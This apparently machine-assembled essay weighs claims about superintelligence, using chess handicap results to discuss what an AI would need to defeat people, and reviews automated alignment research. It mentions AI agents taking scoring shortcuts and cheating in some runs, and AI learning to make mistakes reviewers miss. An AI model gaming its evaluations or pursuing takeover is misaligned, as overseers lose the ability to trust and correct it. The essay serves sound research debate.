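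A critic might reply that abilities tend to go together. Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* mocks Mr. Humman, a chess player who considers himself the equal of the town's champion. Humman excels at one opening and dismisses the champion as a mere all-rounder. In a passage quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025), the character Tessa accepts that a single rating hides many separate skills, but she says the differences are "lined up in mostly the same direction", so Humman can expect to lose anyway.

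Tessa is right about chess, where every skill that matters helps to win the same game. Some of the skills needed for a takeover may also serve a common goal. Planning, programming and finding flaws in software all help an agent to finish long computer tasks, which AI companies train their models on. Someone who says that an AI will be brilliant at hacking but hopeless at organising supplies therefore also has to argue that the skills will arrive in that order. Moral insight is different because an AI can finish most of those tasks without it.

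A weakness in an AI also doesn't always help its opponent. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a LessWrong post, describes a drawn chess position that Stockfish evaluated as a win for itself. Stockfish still easily beats any human, because such positions rarely decide a game. So a pessimist needs to claim only that an AI's weak points wouldn't stop it and that we couldn't steer the contest towards them, not that it would be better than us at everything.

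How well people can check an AI's answers is a better guide to its abilities than human experience is. This may help explain why today's models are stronger at programming than at open-ended research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If an AI learns such a task from human ratings, it will learn to repeat our mistakes. In the 19th century, for example, physicists widely believed, on little evidence, in the ether, a medium supposed to carry light.

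Many moral questions are probably of this kind, since whole societies have been confidently wrong about them. So there is some reason to expect moral insight to come later than engineering skill, though finding a good way to train moral judgement could change that.

### What an extra queen is worth

The prediction that Stockfish will win also assumes that both players start with the same pieces. Chess ratings turn a difference in skill into odds. Counting a draw as half a win, a player with rating $R_1$ can expect to score this share of the points against a player with rating $R_2$:

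$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}.$$

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates their own rating at about 1,100 and gives Stockfish 14 a rating of 3,549. The formula gives the amateur roughly one chance in 1.3 million. But when titotal took away Stockfish's queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. Without two of its bishops, Stockfish won only about half the time. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed some 30 more games to get a win.

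The argument that an AI is so clever it would find a way would have wrongly predicted that Stockfish could win without its queen. Its opponent won with a simple strategy of avoiding terrible mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity, until Stockfish had too few left to set traps. Having more people choose the moves might have helped much less than having extra pieces. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters working together on one move a day against AlphaZero, another very strong program, and the writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero.

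The handicap people need isn't fixed either. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has programs trained to play with a piece missing. Its *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which one of these programs started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2,166. The program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. The humans who won all played with at least 97% accuracy, as judged by Stockfish. The project estimates that a player would need a rating of around 2,400 for an even match at these odds. In fast games, an even match takes a player of nearly international master strength even when the program gives up a queen. Titotal's extra queen would probably not have been enough against this opponent.

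Time also mattered. In games with three minutes a side and two extra seconds per move, the program without a rook performed like a player rated 2,909. In Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes each, it performed like one rated 2,321. It played quickly in both settings, so most of the difference probably came from giving people time to think.

Titotal admits that nobody knows what would be the equivalent of a chess queen in a conflict with a superintelligence. It might be missiles, or the AI's need for people to keep its electricity on. Titotal also notes that the real world allows secrets, betrayal and new technology, all of which favour the cleverer side. Forecasters should state what the AI controls at the start, how long it has before people respond, and what it would have to find out by experiment, though they don't need to give an exact exchange rate between intelligence and missiles.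 Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some knowledge requires experiments, as Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* points out.

Forecasters also tend to leave out the number of workers. Grace notes that building the first atomic bombs took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptional mathematician. Someone who expects one AI slightly cleverer than von Neumann to invent a superior weapon by itself overlooks the work those other people did. A million copies of the AI might make up for them, but the copies would need computers, materials and somewhere to work. The same applies to an optimist's prediction that AI will cure cancer.

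### What would count against it?

A claim that fits every possible result doesn't help us predict which one will occur. Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism showed how easily an appeal to a greater mind can become such a claim. It is less clear what kind of observation would be enough to test such an appeal.

Barnett and colleagues cite the good behaviour of today's models as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. On this view, a pessimist should expect good behaviour now. That is a fair reply, but optimists expect the same, so the observation can't help us choose between the two views. A result counts against a claim only if it was less likely under that claim than under some rival.

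Both sides therefore have to find a case where their predictions differ, and state those predictions before they look at the evidence. Neither has to wait for a superintelligence, because most arguments about one depend on some trend or mechanism that researchers can look for in weaker systems. If the trend goes the wrong way, whoever made the claim should become less confident in it, though the claim isn't refuted.

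### Three common claims

People often say that a superintelligence would find a way to defeat us that we can't foresee. Others say that it would be too wise to harm us, or that it would solve alignment for us. Stated as briefly as that, the three claims do badly:

| Requirement | It would defeat us in a way we can't foresee | It would be too wise to harm us | It would solve alignment for us |
|---|---|---|---|
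| One meaning of "intelligence" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate support for motive | No | No | No |
| One level of capability at one date | No | Yes | No |
| An argued order of difficulty | No | No | No |
| Time, resources and information | No | No | No |
| An observation that would count against it | No | No | In part |

The claim that an AI would defeat us needs only one meaning of "intelligence", which is skill at planning. "Wise" is more ambiguous because it can mean knowing what is right or caring about it. However, an optimist who says the AI would be too wise to harm us can accept that it would have every weapon a pessimist imagines and say it would choose not to use them.

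None of the claims establishes the AI's motives. A pessimist who says only that it would find a way to defeat us assumes that it would be looking for one, and an optimist who says that it would solve alignment for us assumes that it would want us to have the solution. The words "that we can't foresee" cause another problem. If you try to think of a workable plan for defeating us and fail, the pessimist can say that they predicted this, but you would also fail if no such plan existed.

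### Stronger versions

A pessimist can still claim that an AI would use a plan we can't foresee, while specifying the AI's goals, abilities, resources and time. For example, a pessimist could say, "Suppose that training leaves an AI with final goals that give our survival no weight, and that it is far better at planning, hacking and research than people are with the best AI they can trust at the time. If it runs outside our control for two years, with several large data centres and factories that accept its orders, it will probably defeat us." The two years and the factories are only examples. The pessimist would still have to argue that such a situation is likely, and that the skills the AI excels at are the ones that determine who wins.

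Researchers could also partly test this version by staging contests on closed computer networks, in which a strong AI attacks and people defend with help from a weaker one. They could find the handicap that makes the contest even, as chess players have done by giving up rooks or knights. The pessimist's claim would look less plausible if attackers kept needing the same advantages however far ahead their AI was, and more plausible if a small lead in capability made up for larger and larger handicaps. Winning on a closed network wouldn't show that an AI could run a power station, but it would be better evidence than an argument about chess.

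The claim about wisdom becomes much narrower. An optimist can say that if training gives an AI a real concern for people, then the better it predicts the effects of its actions, the less it will harm them by mistake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, and the motive comes from training. The optimist has to accept that an AI without this concern would use the same skill to do harm more effectively. The order of difficulty is easier to defend than before, because foreseeing that a pesticide will poison a river is part of the chemistry and biology the AI is already supposed to know. The AI would still need time to ask people for information that only they can give, such as which losses they would mind most.

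To test the optimist's claim, researchers could train models of several sizes in the same way and count the accidents, such as deleting a file that somebody else was using. If larger models caused as many accidents on equally difficult tasks, the optimist would be wrong. But even if the claim is right, we still wouldn't know whether training will produce the concern in the first place, which is what most people want to know when they ask whether an AI will be safe.

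The claim about alignment is the best supported, because AI has begun to do some alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, a problem that resembles the one people will face with a superintelligence. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the right answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days on four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

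However, when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found shortcuts that let them score well without solving the task they had been set. For example, they noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem is often correct.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception and flattery. The agents invented training methods, tried them on small models and improved them for up to two days. For all ten failures, the leading method also worked on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had suggested methods, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because they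 had about 150 attempts at each failure and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also caught and excluded cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs.

People had already worked out how to measure all these failures. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important step in alignment research, judging from all the evidence whether the next AI is safe to use, is much harder to check. An AI that has learned to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the first sign of one could be a disaster.

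They give the example of ten research papers that each suggest the next AI isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. To put numbers on this, start with an even chance that it is, and let each paper's result be three times as likely if it isn't. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds in favour of safety by

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049.$$

If all ten papers depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave a 25% chance that the AI has goals of its own. The overall judgement could then be far too confident even if each paper is correct within its limits.

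An optimist who takes account of all this can claim that AI agents like those of 2026, given good tests and a few days of computing, can find ways to reduce the alignment failures that people already know how to measure. The tests and the monitoring for cheating reduce the need to trust the agents' motives. The claim would be weaker if the improvements regularly disappeared on larger models, as happened to Wen and colleagues. The optimist also has to grant that similar agents can speed up capabilities research, so the claim doesn't imply that alignment will be ready in time.

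The optimist could go further if agents proved good at judging evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this by giving agents finished research projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ended. Agents that regularly drew the right conclusions from the early notes and experiments would have a track record, though not yet on whether a superintelligence is safe.

### Do these rules favour people who expect nothing to happen?

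A pessimist or an optimist might complain that the requirements burden everyone except sceptics who doubt that superintelligence will ever exist. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* calls these sceptics "Fizzlers". They don't need to explain how an AI would defeat an army or cure a disease, because they don't think it will do either.

Sceptics often make strong claims too, and the same rules apply to them. One position in the taxonomy is that intelligence has a fundamental ceiling at about the human level. Anyone who holds this view has to say which tasks it covers, since machines already far exceed humans at chess. Stockfish 17 is rated 3,640, while titotal gives the leading human player, Magnus Carlsen, 2,853. They also have to say what would change their mind. Otherwise they can raise the ceiling whenever a machine passes it, and insist that the task never required real intelligence.

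Sceptics also can't treat an opponent's incomplete argument as proof of the opposite. If a pessimist hasn't said how long a takeover would need, their case is incomplete, but that doesn't make the takeover any harder for the AI. Someone who refuses to make any prediction satisfies all six requirements, but then they can't offer us any reassurance.

It is also easy to get an impressive number out of a list of doubts. A commenter on the taxonomy counts around 50 counterarguments and calculates that, if each has just a 1% chance of being true, the chance that at least one of them is true is

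$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%.$$

This calculation assumes that the counterarguments are independent and that any one of them, if correct, would be enough to remove the danger. A pessimist could list 50 ways for AI to destroy us, give each a 1% chance, and reach 39.5% by the same method. Either side could raise its figure by splitting one item into three and giving each part 1%. To use the calculation fairly, both sides would need to justify each 1% and explain why they treat the items as independent.

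### Can we reason about minds that we can't understand?

Another objection is that a superintelligence would do things we can't imagine, so we can't be expected to describe its plans or predict its needs. If the requirements rule out everything we can't describe, they rule out the feature that makes superintelligence important.

But none of them requires anyone to describe the plan. Someone who bets on Stockfish can't name a single move it will make, but knows its goal, which pieces it has and what result would lose the bet. As Arbital notes, Vingean uncertainty is incompatible with the view that we can know nothing about minds greater than our own. We might even learn something without knowing the goal. If we found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, whatever the aliens wanted it for. If a mind were so far beyond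 us that we could know nothing about it, we would have no grounds to predict that it would win.

A forecast can legitimately allow for surprises. When the Leela project began training programs to play with pieces missing, its organisers didn't imagine that within two years one of the programs would be beating grandmasters while playing without a rook. In fast games against players in the world's top 50, it has won 39, drawn 11 and lost 9. Results like this are a good reason to leave room for methods nobody has thought of. A pessimist may therefore assign some probability to unknown methods of attack without listing them, as long as they also allow for unknown defences.
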